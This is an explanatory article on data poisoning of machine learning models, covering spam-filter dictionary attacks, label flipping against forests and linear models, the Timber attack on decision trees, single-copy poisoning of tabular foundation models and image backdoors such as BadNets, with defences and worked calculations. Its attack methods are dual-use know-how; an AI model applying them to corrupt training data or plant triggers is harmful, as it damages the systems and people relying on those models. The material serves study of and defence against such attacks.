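# Data poisoning attacks on machine learning: how they depend on data type, model family and perturbation method

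## What is data poisoning, and what can an attacker change?

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine learning model's training data to make the trained model misbehave. The attacker only needs to get altered or extra examples into that data, which developers often gather from the web, users or other organisations, and doesn't have to break into the model or the computer that runs it. Data poisoning is part of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that exploit the way models learn from data. Research on it began with email filters and network security in the early 2000s, and researchers have since poisoned models of images, text, speech and tables.

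### How a model learns from labelled examples

Suppose a company trains a spam filter on 1,000 emails, 500 spam and 500 legitimate. Software first turns each email into features, which are numbers that describe it. For example, there could be one feature for each word in a vocabulary, equal to 1 if the email contains the word and 0 if it doesn't. Email $i$ has features $x_i$ and a label $y_i$, which is 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate. The model is a function $f$ that takes the features and returns a score. It contains adjustable numbers called parameters. In the simplest case, the parameters are weights, one per word, and the score is the sum of the weights of the words present.

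Training means choosing the parameters. A loss function $\ell$ measures how far the score lies from the label. One common choice is the squared error, $(f(x)-y)^2$: a spam email with a score of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the loss, and one with a score of 0.2 adds 0.64. The learning algorithm looks for the function with the smallest total loss over the training set, which Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, write in a form that here becomes

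$$f^* = \arg\min_{f} \sum_{i=1}^{1000} \ell(f(x_i), y_i).$$

Many algorithms start from arbitrary weights, compute which direction each weight should move to reduce the sum, move it slightly that way, and repeat. Naive Bayes, the method behind most early spam filters, instead counts how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail and combines the resulting probabilities as if words occurred independently.

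Minimising the loss on old emails is only useful if new emails resemble them. Barreno and colleagues call this assumption stationarity, and a poisoning attacker deliberately violates it. The attacker, who wants the model to give wrong answers, contributes some of the thousand terms in the sum, and the formula weights them the same as the rest.

With a poison budget of 1%, the attacker controls ten of the thousand emails. These barely affect much of what the filter learns, but they can have a large effect where it has few other examples. For example, suppose that "meeting" occurs in 200 legitimate emails and 20 spam emails, while "tender" occurs in four legitimate emails and no spam. If the attacker adds ten spam emails containing both words, the share of spam among emails with "meeting" rises from 9% (20 of 220) to 13% (30 of 230). Among emails with "tender", it rises from zero to 71% (10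 of 14). Real filters reduce such jumps by pulling the scores of rare words towards a neutral value, but the same ten emails still affect rare words much more than common ones.

### Poisoning and evasion

An attacker can also leave the training data alone and disguise an input to a trained model, which is called evasion. In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), Wittel and Wu tried this by adding common English words to a short spam message. SpamBayes, a popular free filter, classified only 16 of 1,000 variants as spam when they added 50 words, and none when they added 200. CRM114, another filter, caught every variant. The attack changed neither filter, so it could help only the padded messages.

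Poisoning changes the filter, so the damage extends to emails that the attacker didn't write. A message padded with innocent words can evade the filter and later poison it. If the message gets through, the recipient reports it, and the filter retrains on it as spam, the filter becomes more likely to block legitimate emails that contain those words.

### The three goals

The current reference for classifying these attacks is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), last updated in March 2025. It classifies attacks by the stage of learning at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge, regardless of data type. It separates poisoning that breaks a model's availability from poisoning that breaks its integrity, and within integrity it distinguishes targeted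 attacks from backdoors.

An availability attack lowers the model's overall accuracy. Against the spam filter, the attacker wants to cause so many errors that the company switches it off. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues added emails to SpamBayes's training set that each contained an entire dictionary and were labeled as spam, so that ordinary words became signs of spam. With 101 such emails in a training set of 10,000, the filter misclassified so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing from it. They acknowledged that the attack was much larger when measured by volume of text. At 204 attack emails, 2% of the messages, the version built from 90,000 words of Usenet newsgroup postings contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail together. The poisoning rate therefore depends heavily on whether it counts messages or words.

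A targeted attack changes the prediction for one or a few chosen inputs, which the attacker leaves unmodified at test time. For example, a rival bidder might want the company to miss one particular offer. Nelson and colleagues tested what they called a focused attack, in which the poisoned emails contained words the attacker expected to find in the target email. They sent 300 attack emails to an inbox of 5,000. When they guessed only 30% of the target's words, the attack changed the filter's classification of 60% of the 20 target emails they tried.

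In a backdoor attack, the model gives a chosen output whenever an input contains a trigger. The attacker could place an invented word in ten harmless emails that the company labels as legitimate, then put the same word into later spam. Every training example with that word is labelled legitimate, but whether this outweighs the ordinary signs of spam depends on the model. The filter handles mail without the word as before. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) divides attacks mainly by the access they need. Availability and targeted attacks need access only to the training data, whereas backdoor attacks also need access to the test input. Vassilev and colleagues trace the first backdoor poisoning to work on image classifiers in 2017, more than a decade after availability and targeted attacks appeared in the literature.

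Older papers use "integrity" and "availability" differently. Barreno's group at Berkeley defined an integrity attack as one that lets something harmful through, and an availability attack as one that makes the system reject legitimate use. They therefore classified the focused attack on a single email as an availability attack, whereas in NIST's scheme it is a targeted integrity violation.

### What the attacker knows

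In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the victim's system, including the training data, the learning algorithm and its settings. Few real attackers know this much, but the assumption gives a worst case for judging a model. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or none of this.

According to *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), most published black-box poisoning attacks fall somewhere in between. The attacker collects a similar set of emails, trains a surrogate model on it to stand in for the company's filter, and builds the poison against the surrogate, hoping that it will transfer, meaning that it will also work on the real filter. Vassilev and colleagues would call this gray-box. A paper's list of assumptions is therefore a better guide than its label to what the attacker had to know.

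The attacker may also know something about the inputs the model will face later. Nelson and colleagues represented this knowledge as the probability that each word will appear in the victim's next legitimate email. Adding a word to the attack email never lowers the expected spam score of that next email, so an attacker who knows nothing about it does best by including every possible word, which the dictionary attack approximates. An attacker who knows exactly what the next email will say needs only the words in it, so the attack email can be smaller.

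Apart from what the attacker knows, attacks differ in whether they depend on a particular learning algorithm. A model-agnostic attack, such as changing labels at random, is designed without reference to any algorithm. A model-specific attack relies on how a particular algorithm works, so the attacker needs either white-box knowledge of the victim model or a surrogate that is similar enough to it.

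### What the attacker changes

The perturbation method is the kind of change the attacker makes to the data. Each method requires a different kind of control over the company's thousand emails.

| Perturbation method | The change, at a budget of ten emails | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Ten legitimate emails receive the label "spam"; their text stays as it was | The labelling, for example through a button for reporting spam |
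| Feature values | Words appear in or vanish from ten existing emails; their labels stay | The content of emails that the company will train on |
| Set of examples | Ten new emails join the training set | An email account, if the company trains on what it receives |
| Trigger | An invented word appears in ten training emails and again in later spam | The content of some emails before training and after it |

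In label flipping, the attacker changes only the labels. Clean-label attacks use poison samples whose labels a human would accept as correct. NIST treats this requirement as a limit on the attacker's capability, since in many systems someone else does the labelling. The dictionary attack meets the requirement because its poison emails enter the training set labelled as spam, and a human would agree that an unsolicited list of 90,000 words is spam.

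An attacker can also combine these methods, for example by adding a new email, giving it a false label and then adjusting its words. All of these methods act on the data, unlike model poisoning, in which the attacker alters the model's parameters directly.

### The kinds of model

The way the filter learns determines how much ten emails can change it. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, so its decision boundary, the surface that separates the two classes, is flat. A basic support vector machine is also a linear model, but training places the boundary to leave the widest possible margin between the classes. Only the examples on or inside that margin, or on the wrong side of it, determine where the boundary goes, so removing the others would have no effect.

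Nearest-neighbour methods store the training emails instead of fitting weights. They give a new email the majority label among the few stored emails most similar to it, so a poison sample affects only predictions for emails similar to it.

A decision tree classifies an email by checking one feature at a time, such as whether it contains the word "invoice" or has more than three links. A random forest trains many trees on random portions of the data and combines their predictions by majority vote. Boosted trees are another common ensemble, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.

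Neural networks pass the input features through layers of weighted sums with a simple non-linear step between them. The inner layers turn each input into a vector called an embedding, and similar inputs tend to have embeddings that are close together. The last layer classifies the embedding. Because the network learns its own features, poison can influence them as well as the final decision.

Large pretrained models are neural networks that a developer trains once on a very large, general dataset. Others then adapt them to their own tasks, which is called fine-tuning. An attacker can poison the data at either stage. If the company fine-tunes a pretrained language model on its thousand emails, ten poison samples are 1% of the fine-tuning data but a tiny fraction of all the data the model has been trained on.

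### Measuring an attack

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model gives the output the attacker wanted. For a backdoor in the spam filter, if testers insert the trigger into 500 fresh spam emails and the filter passes 450 of them, the rate is 90%. Accuracy on clean data is the share of fresh, untampered emails that the filter classifies correctly.

Neither attack success rate nor clean accuracy means much alone. A filter so damaged that it passes every email has an attack success rate of 100%, but its clean accuracy on an even mix of spam and legitimate mail is 50%, which the company would notice within a day. Vassilev and colleagues observe that ordinary accuracy monitoring usually reveals an availability attack for this reason. A clean accuracy of 97% does not show whether a filter contains a backdoor, because the clean test emails do not contain the trigger.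 A careful experiment also reports how much of the triggered spam an unpoisoned filter lets through, since some of it would have arrived without the attack.

Each attempt at a targeted attack has only one target input, so researchers repeat the whole procedure with different targets and report the share of attempts that succeeded. They measure the success of an availability attack by the fall in clean accuracy.

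### From spam filters to support vector machines

Early writers on spam used "Bayesian poisoning" for both evasion and training-time attacks. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) reviews their findings. Graham-Cumming's own two attacks from 2004, on the POPFile spam filter, would now be called evasion. In the first, adding random words got 0.04% of the modified spam delivered. The second worked better. He sent 10,000 messages to one user, used hidden remote images to learn which had arrived, and trained a second filter on the results to find words that would get spam past POPFile. That second filter was an early model similar to what is now called a surrogate model.

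A technical report from March 2004 arguably describes an earlier poisoning attack than the one Vassilev and colleagues call the first known, in which researchers in 2006 misled a system that generated signatures of computer worms by feeding it fake suspicious traffic. In the report, *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004) added 100 common English words to the body of every spam email in a public collection and two more to its subject line, then trained a naive Bayes filter on the collection. The share of true spam among the emails it flagged fell from 85% to 67%. The filter still caught practically all the spam, slightly more than before, but it wrongly flagged more legitimate mail. The altered spam made up about 17% of the collection, a large share for an attacker to control, and Stern and colleagues conceded that a real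 attack would need the most active spammers to cooperate.

Also in 2006, Barreno and colleagues proposed a general scheme for classifying attacks on learning systems, using network intrusion detection as their example. They called attacks that influence training "causative" and those that do not "exploratory". The same year, Graham-Cumming tried to poison a filter so that it would let spam through. He sent it emails that each contained a single random string of letters. The filter learned them all as spam, which was meant to dilute the weight of every real spam word. It took 341,700 of these emails to get 101 of 3,417 spam messages delivered, and he concluded that Bayesian poisoning was real, "but either impractical or defeatable".

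Two years later the dictionary attack needed 1% of the messages. The two results are compatible because the attackers had different aims. Poisoned messages that the filter learns as spam can easily make legitimate words look like signs of spam, but they can make words that already indicate spam look legitimate only by dilution, which is very slow.

In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) continued the work on intrusion detection, studying how an attacker could distort a detector's model of normal network traffic so that it would miss later attacks. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, then calculated what poison to add, instead of guessing which words would be useful. They used 100 examples to train a support vector machine to tell two handwritten digits apart, and added one poison sample. To make it, they started with an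 ordinary image, flipped its label, and adjusted its pixels step by step in whichever direction raised the error most. In the runs they displayed, that single image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%, while flipping the label alone did much less damage. Results varied widely between runs on such small samples, and the attacker knew the algorithm and all the training data, which they called generally unrealistic.

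## What can false labels alone do, and which models do they mislead?

Many attackers can change the labels in training data but not the features. People who report emails as spam, rate products or label images for pay, for example, can attack only by flipping labels. Biggio and colleagues, by contrast, added a single image to a support vector machine's training data, and its altered pixels caused most of the damage.

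The damage from label flipping depends on which examples the attacker chooses. An attacker can flip labels at random without knowing the model, but to find the most damaging flips, the attacker has to predict how each one will affect training.

### Random flips

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared a linear support vector machine, a random forest of 100 trees and logistic regression (a linear model that converts its score into a probability). They used two datasets of small greyscale images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), each with ten classes. They trained each model on 8,000 images, gave 5%, 10% or 20% of those images a random wrong label, and measured accuracy on 2,000 clean test images.

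| Model | MNIST, clean accuracy | Points lost at 5%, 10%, 20% | Fashion-MNIST, clean accuracy | Points lost at 5%, 10%, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90.1% | 2.4, 4.2, 7.1 | 83.0% | 1.9, 3.2, 5.0 |
| Linear support vector machine | 84.0% | 2.8, 3.6, 5.0 | 76.7% | 5.2, 6.6, 6.0 |
| Random forest | 94.8% | 0.6, 0.4, 0.8 | 84.6% | 0.7, 0.6, 0.2 |

The forest's losses range from 4 to 15 test images out of 2,000, and Khan and Abusaqer used a single random seed, so the differences among the six losses are probably noise. The linear models' losses are too large to be noise. An example that a linear model already classifies confidently has little effect on the model's weights. Flipping the example's label turns it into a large error, which shifts the weights that the model uses for every other image.

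This task was easy for the forest because the flipped labels were spread across nine wrong classes. With 20% of labels flipped, about 80% of the images in a group of similar images keep their true label, and only about 2% get any particular wrong one. In a two-class problem, the single wrong label would appear on about 20% of them.

Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning*, tested random forests on four two-class tabular datasets describing musk molecules, Android apps, emails and eye scans. Flipping 10% of the labels at random lowered an ordinary forest's accuracy by between 1.9 and 3.4 points. Flipping 35% lowered it by 22 points on the molecules, 23 on the apps and 17 on the emails. Random changes to the features, such as setting values to zero or outside their valid range, made little difference.

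A rough calculation shows why the damage grows so unevenly. Suppose a model predicts the majority label among the five training rows nearest to a new row, and all five originally had the right label. If the attacker flips 10% of labels, the chance that at least three of the five are false is 0.9%. If the attacker flips 35%, the chance is 24%. A forest is more complicated, but it also depends on small groups of similar rows, and false labels do little damage until they become the majority in some of those groups.

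Anisetti and colleagues also tested a defence that splits the training data into up to 21 separate parts, trains a forest on each, and has the forests vote. With 21 forests and 35% of labels flipped, the loss in accuracy fell from 22 points to 7 on the molecules and from 23 to 1 on the apps, and there was no loss on the emails. On clean emails, however, the defence lowered accuracy from 94.9% with a single forest to 90.1%, because each forest trained on only a twenty-first of the data. The single forest was still more accurate with 10% of labels flipped and fell behind only at 15%, which is a lot of labels for most attackers to control.

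### Flips chosen to do the most damage

An attacker with full knowledge of the model could in principle find the most damaging set of label flips by trying every set, but with 1,000 training examples and a budget of ten flips, there are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ of them. For many models the attacker can instead follow a gradient, the direction in which a small change raises the error fastest, as Biggio and colleagues did with pixels. Decision trees have no useful gradient, because most small changes leave a tree's structure the same, and the rest change it abruptly by replacing one split with another.

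Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori (2024), in *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees*, presented what they describe as the first white-box poisoning attack designed for trees. The attack greedily makes the single most damaging label flip, then looks for the next. A naive version would train a new tree for every candidate flip, which means 2.5 million trees for 500 flips in a training set of 5,000. Timber gets the same result with much less retraining because a single flip usually leaves most of the tree unchanged.

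To see when a flip matters, it helps to know how a tree chooses its splits. At each node, the training algorithm looks for the question that best separates the classes. It measures how mixed a group of examples is by its entropy,

$$H = -p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p),$$

where $p$ is the share of positive examples. Entropy is 0 when all the labels agree and 1 when they are evenly divided. The information gain of a split is the entropy of the whole group minus the average entropy of the two sides, weighted by their size, and the algorithm takes the split with the largest gain.

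Calzavara and colleagues give a small example with eleven training examples. The best split puts four positives and one negative on the left, and two positives and four negatives on the right. The entropies are 0.99 for the whole group, 0.72 for the left and 0.92 for the right, so the gain is

$$0.99 - \tfrac{5}{11}(0.72) - \tfrac{6}{11}(0.92) \approx 0.16.$$

If the attacker flips one of the positives on the left, that side becomes three against two and the gain falls to 0.05, so another split may now have a larger gain and replace this one. If the attacker flips the lone negative on the left, that side becomes pure and the gain rises to 0.44. Flipping a positive on the right gives 0.31, and flipping a negative there gives 0.07. These are the only possible gains after one flip, because the gain depends on how many positives and negatives are on each side, not on which example is flipped.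 Timber can therefore compute in advance, while the tree is growing, which flips would change the split at each node. In Timber, an example is stable at a node if flipping its label would leave that node's split in place.

The attack then goes as follows:

1. Train a tree on the clean data and record the stable examples at every node.
2. For each candidate flip, follow the example down the tree to the first node where it isn't stable. Retrain only the sub-tree that starts there, and measure how much accuracy the whole tree loses.
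3. Make the flip that causes the largest loss.
4. Train a new tree on the poisoned data and repeat until the budget runs out.

In another example from Calzavara and colleagues, the affected sub-tree contains only 400 of the 1,000 training examples. For a random forest, Timber does this in every tree and measures how much accuracy the whole forest loses. The method doesn't extend easily to boosted trees, since each tree depends on the errors of the trees before it. A faster variant starts with the flips that need the least retraining and accepts the first one that does any damage.

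The experiments used forests of up to 15 trees and flipped the labels of positive examples only, up to 10% of the training set. The main measure of damage was the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged examples that are positive with the share of positives that the model finds. A perfect model scores 1. The table shows the scores at a budget of 10%, with and without two defences.

| Dataset | Clean | After Timber | With relabelling by neighbours | With bagging |
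|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Wine | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Spambase | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Breast-Cancer | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

The first defence compares each training example with its nearest neighbours and, if enough of them agree on a label, gives the example that label. The second, bagging, trains between 5 and 40 classifiers on small subsets of the data and takes a majority vote, much like the scheme of Anisetti and colleagues. Calzavara and colleagues tuned both defences for the best possible score. Across both versions of the attack, the F1 score was still about 0.16 below the clean model's on average. On Breast-Cancer, however, where a single question separates the classes almost perfectly, bagging completely undid Timber's damage.

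On Musk2, Timber took 1 hour 41 minutes, while the ordinary greedy attack hadn't finished after ten hours. The fast variant took 29 minutes and did more damage there, lowering the score to 0.34. On the other three datasets, it did less damage than the full attack.

These effects are much larger than those of random flipping, which Calzavara and colleagues left out of their comparison because it did so little at these budgets. Knowing the model explains only part of the difference. On Musk2, the better of two attacks that ignored the model still lowered the score to 0.49. The restriction to positive examples probably explains much of this. Anisetti and colleagues count 1,017 musk molecules among the 6,598 in that dataset. If those are the positives, a 10% budget is enough to mislabel about 65% of them, and almost any choice of flips would do serious harm. The forests were also small and trained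 without random resampling of the data, so larger forests might hold up better. An attacker who doesn't know the forest would have to rely on transfer.

### One wrongly labelled copy

Random flips and Timber are availability attacks that need hundreds of false labels to do serious damage, but an attacker who wants to change a single prediction may need only one false label.

Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested this on three trained models and on TabICL and TabPFN, which work differently from the models described so far. Both are neural networks that their developers train in advance, mostly on large numbers of synthetic tables. A company gives the model a set of labelled rows, known as the context, together with a new row. The model reads them all at prediction time and labels the new row in one pass, without training on the company's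 data. The context takes the place of the training set, so a false row affects the next prediction.

In this simple attack, the attacker knows the target row's feature values and overwrites one to five rows of the data with those same values and the wrong label. For example, someone who records loan outcomes could file a copy of their own application marked "approved" before the model processes the real one.

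Alparslan used 30 public two-class datasets with only numerical features. He reduced each to at most 3,000 rows and used up to 2,400 of them as context. He drew 1,480 target rows from these datasets and counted an attack only if the model had classified the target correctly before it. He retrained the random forest, CatBoost (a library for boosted trees) and logistic regression from scratch on each poisoned set. The table gives the average attack success rate over the datasets.

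| Model | One copy | Three copies | Five copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 98.7% | 99% | 99% |
| TabPFN | 65% | 97% | 99% |
| TabICL | 53% | 94% | 99% |
| CatBoost | 52% | 93% | 99% |
| Logistic regression | 1.8% | 5% | 9% |

In a context of 2,400 rows, one copy is a poisoning rate of 0.04%.

The damage comes from the false label rather than from the added copy of the target. Alparslan repeated every test with copies that had the true label, and in all those runs, across five models, only one correct prediction turned wrong. A single true copy also corrected 79% of the predictions that TabICL had originally got wrong and 84% of those that TabPFN had.

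The attack also has little effect on rows the attacker did not target. Alparslan measured the performance of TabICL and TabPFN on these other test rows by the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive above a random negative. The AUC changed by no more than 0.001 on average, so a company that monitors only overall performance would not notice the attack.

The averages hide large differences between datasets. One copy flipped every target for both TabICL and TabPFN on a dataset of brain recordings, but no targets for either model on a dataset of pulsar observations. The study is a single-author preprint that used datasets chosen from those on which the two models already did well, so its numbers don't give a general rate for tabular data. However, the gap between the forest and logistic regression is probably too wide for the choice of datasets to explain.

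### Why a forest is easy to fool on one row

The forest's 98.7% follows almost directly from how it trains. Each tree gets its own bootstrap sample, which the algorithm makes by drawing $n$ times from the $n$ training rows and putting each row back after drawing it. The chance that a particular row never comes up is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^n \approx e^{-1} \approx 0.37,$$

so a given row enters about 63% of the samples. Alparslan's forests had 100 trees, and about 63 of them would therefore contain the false copy.

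Each tree keeps splitting until all the training rows in each leaf have the same label. The copy and the target have identical features, so they end up in the same leaf, and that leaf has the copy's wrong label. About 63 trees therefore vote for the wrong label, whatever the other 37 do. This number varies between forests with a standard deviation of about 5, so it stays above 50 more than 99% of the time.

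A false copy can fail to mislead the forest if the data already contain a genuine row with the same features and the true label. A tree can't separate the two rows, so a leaf containing both can't be pure. With one of each, either is equally likely to outnumber the other in a tree's sample, and the 14% of trees whose samples contain neither will mostly vote for the true label. Consistent with this, all 16 targets that the forest still classified correctly after one false copy had a genuine duplicate in the data.

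The same kind of forest lost less than one point of accuracy when Khan and Abusaqer flipped 1,600 of its 8,000 labels. The two findings are compatible. A clean test image is hardly ever identical to a mislabelled training image. Each tree is trained on a different sample and considers different features, so the test image shares a leaf with different training images from tree to tree. Most of those have true labels, and voting removes the errors caused by the rest. Alparslan's copy shares a leaf with the target in every tree trained on it, so those trees all make the same mistake and voting can't remove it. A model can be very resistant to random flips and still be easy to fool on one chosen row, so a test with random flips won't reveal this weakness.

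The splitting defence of Anisetti and colleagues should, in principle, help here. If each training row goes to only one of 21 forests, one false copy can change only one vote, and the attacker would need about eleven copies in different forests. They tested the defence only against random changes.

### Nearby rows and averages

Logistic regression is at the other extreme because it fits its weights to all the rows together, so one false row among 2,400 barely changes them. In Alparslan's tests, one copy changed the predicted probability of the wrong label by a median of 0.003. The model can't fit a single row separately from the rest, which protects it here but also makes it less accurate. Its average AUC without an attack was 0.885, the lowest of the five models, compared with 0.922 for the forest and 0.962 for TabPFN.

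Averaging over all rows protects a model only when each class has many rows. On a credit-card dataset where the rarer class made up 0.2% of rows, five copies flipped 56% of the targets for logistic regression. The training data contained only about four genuine rows of that class, so adding five copies with its label more than doubled its size. Averaging also doesn't protect against large numbers of label flips spread over the data, which caused losses of up to 7 points in Khan and Abusaqer's experiment.

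CatBoost comes between the two. It ran with 1,000 trees of depth six, each with at most 64 leaves. With 2,400 training rows, a false copy would share its leaf with 36 others on average, which weakens its effect in any one tree. Training then fits later trees to the remaining errors, including the apparent error on the false copy. This may be why one copy works about half the time and three nearly always do, but Alparslan leaves the question open. CatBoost also failed on different datasets from TabICL and TabPFN. On the pulsar data, one copy fooled CatBoost 59% of the time but never fooled TabICL or TabPFN.

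### How the copy works inside TabPFN and TabICL

TabPFN makes its decision by a weighted vote. It gives every row in the context a weight according to how relevant the row is to the target, and the weights add up to 1. The predicted probability of the wrong label is the total weight of the rows that have it:

$$\pi_{\text{wrong}} = a_{\text{genuine}} + a_{\text{copies}},$$

where $a_{\text{genuine}}$ is the weight of the genuine rows with that label and $a_{\text{copies}}$ is the weight of the attacker's copies. The prediction flips when the sum exceeds 0.5.

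Among the targets that flipped after one copy, the copy had on average only 31% of the weight in this vote, although no row can be more similar to the target. The share of genuine rows of the wrong class rose from 11% before the attack to 45%. If it had stayed at 11%, the wrong label would have had at most 42% of the weight, and the typical target would have kept its true label. The false copy therefore also made TabPFN give more weight to other rows whose labels were correct. With three copies, the copies had 72% of the weight and the true label had only 4%, so the model predicted the wrong label with high confidence.

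TabICL uses the context to turn the target into an embedding, which a small neural network classifies, so there is no such vote to inspect. Alparslan compared the direction of the target's embedding with the average embedding of each class, using the cosine, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and falls as the angle between them grows. For targets that flipped after one copy, the cosine between the embeddings before and after the attack was 0.78. With five copies it was 0.51. The class averages hardly moved, with cosines of at least 0.998, because one copy is a tiny part of its class.

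The false copy moves the target towards the wrong class and leaves the classes where they were. Before the attack, about one of the 25 genuine rows nearest to the target's embedding had the wrong label. After one copy was added, about 21 of the nearest 25 had it for targets that flipped, and about 7 for targets that didn't. Alparslan measured what changed inside the two models but didn't intervene in their workings, so the measurements don't establish which change caused the flip.

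Like the forest, TabICL and TabPFN lose little overall accuracy to false labels. Alparslan cites work by Biloš and colleagues in which flipping the labels of the most central context rows lowered such models' overall performance by only a few percentage points.

### What the attacker needs, and how the copy shows up

The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the model, since the same copy works against four of the five. But they need write access to the data and must know the target's exact features before the prediction, which most outsiders don't. With a trained model, the attacker also has to add the false row before the next training run. When TabICL or TabPFN reads its context directly from a table in daily use, the attacker can add the row just before the prediction and delete it afterwards. This leaves no trace unless the company logs the context.

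Alparslan deliberately chose the most conspicuous form of the attack, an exact copy, which is easy to find. Checking the context for duplicates of each new row before predicting caught every falsely labelled copy in his experiments. On clean data, the check raised a false alarm for 2% of rows on average, but for 29% on a mammography dataset with many identical rows.

He didn't test near-copies, which would pass this check. The relabelling defence that Calzavara and colleagues used against Timber might catch a single near-copy if the genuine rows around it all had the true label. Five near-copies would be harder to catch with a defence that checks each row's four nearest neighbours, because each near-copy's neighbours could be the other four, which also have false labels.

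## Why do backdoors work on so many kinds of model?

The false copies in Alparslan's tests changed the prediction for only one row, whereas a backdoor can work on any input to which the attacker adds the trigger. The poison samples can be as varied as ordinary data, as long as they share the trigger and the label the attacker wants.

The attacker picks a trigger that clean data hardly ever contain. A poison sample's other features usually match its true class, so a model that ignores the trigger fails to predict the attacker's label, which raises the training loss. Using the trigger lets the model fit the poison samples without changing its predictions on clean data, so minimising the loss favours using it, whatever the algorithm. A linear model can give the trigger a large weight, a decision tree can split on it, and a neural network can develop an internal feature that responds to it. Nearest-neighbour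 methods are harder to fool this way because they don't learn which features matter, so a trigger that changes one feature out of thousands hardly affects which stored examples are closest.

### The first image backdoors

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, considered a company that pays someone else to train its image classifier. The trainer, who is the attacker, could change anything about the training, but created the backdoors mainly by poisoning the data. Gu and colleagues copied random training images, added a trigger to the copies, changed their labels and trained the network on the enlarged set.

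On MNIST, a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner was enough to trigger a backdoor. That corner is dark in every clean image, so the trigger never occurs by accident. The experiments used a small convolutional network, which slides pattern detectors called filters across the image, and covered all 90 ways of making it mistake one digit for another. At most 0.09% of triggered images failed to get the attacker's label, and the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. In another version, the trigger made the network label each digit as the next one up. The network still had to recognise the digit to do this, and it gave the attacker's label more than 99% of the time.

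They then trained a network on 8,612 images of US traffic signs. When a stop sign carried a trigger the size of a Post-it note, the network misread it as a speed-limit sign 90% to 94% of the time. Average accuracy on clean images was 90.0% without the backdoor and 87.1% to 90.2% with it, depending on the trigger. Accuracy on speed-limit signs, the class that received the false labels, fell from 88% to between 76% and 85%, so a company that checked each class separately might have noticed.

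The networks developed parts that served only the backdoor. In the digit network, some first-layer filters responded specifically to the trigger. A traffic-sign network had no such filters, but three groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger was present.

The attacker in Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, has much less power. This attacker can only add images, and knows neither the network nor its training data. Chen and colleagues trained DeepID, a nine-layer convolutional network for recognising faces, using a dataset of about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. Their blended attack mixes a trigger image $k$ into a face $x$:

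$$x' = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)x.$$

The attacker can keep the blend ratio $\alpha$ low in the training images, where someone might inspect them, and raise it at test time. After training on 115 poison images with a Hello Kitty cartoon blended in at 2%, the network identified 83% of test faces as the target person when the cartoon was blended into them at 20%. With 577 poison images, it identified 99.9% as the target. Accuracy on clean faces stayed within one percentage point of the original 97.8%. The attack success rates are conservative, since a match counted only if the network gave it a probability above 0.85.

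A pair of glasses also worked as a trigger, succeeding around 90% of the time after 57 poison images. Real glasses worn by people were less reliable. Of five friends who posed in sunglasses, two fooled the network in every photo after 40 poison images, but the other three still failed in some photos after 200.

### Six rows are enough, or 0.6%

Suppose a logistic regression screens loan applications and gives the ones the attacker wants approved a score of −3, which is a 5% probability of approval. The attacker adds $m$ similar applications to the training data, each labelled "approved" and with an unusual code in a field that is otherwise empty. The code is a new feature, equal to 1 in these rows and 0 in all other training rows. If the other weights stay fixed, training changes only the code's weight, $w$.

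A poison row now has a score of $w-3$. Most developers add a penalty on large weights, called regularisation, so that the model doesn't rely too heavily on any one feature. With a penalty of $w^2/2$, training minimises

$$m \log\left(1+e^{3-w}\right) + \frac{w^2}{2}.$$

At the minimum the derivative is zero, which gives

$$m\,\sigma(3-w) = w, \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The left side is how strongly the poison rows push the weight up. Each row contributes the probability of refusal that the model still gives it. The right side is how strongly the penalty pushes the weight towards zero.

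| Poison rows | Trigger weight | Score with the trigger | Probability of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 5% |
| 3 | 2.1 | −0.9 | 29% |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 64% |
| 100 | 5.8 | 2.8 | 94% |

The prediction changes when $w$ passes 3. At that point each poison row pulls with strength ½, so $m/2 = 3$ and the break-even number is six. That number is the same whether the company has a thousand clean rows or a million, because the code is 0 in all of them and its weight never affects their scores.

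This changes if training averages the loss over all $n$ rows, as in the models that Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) analyse in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*. With a penalty of $\lambda w^2/2$, the equation becomes

$$\frac{m}{n}\,\sigma(3-w) = \lambda w,$$

and the break-even point is now a share of the data, $m/n = 6\lambda$. For $\lambda = 0.001$ it is 0.6%, which means 6 rows in 1,000 but 600 in 100,000. Averaging isn't what protects the model, since dividing the whole formula by $n$ would leave the best weight unchanged. The penalty protects it, because with a fixed $\lambda$ the penalty grows relative to each single row as the dataset grows.

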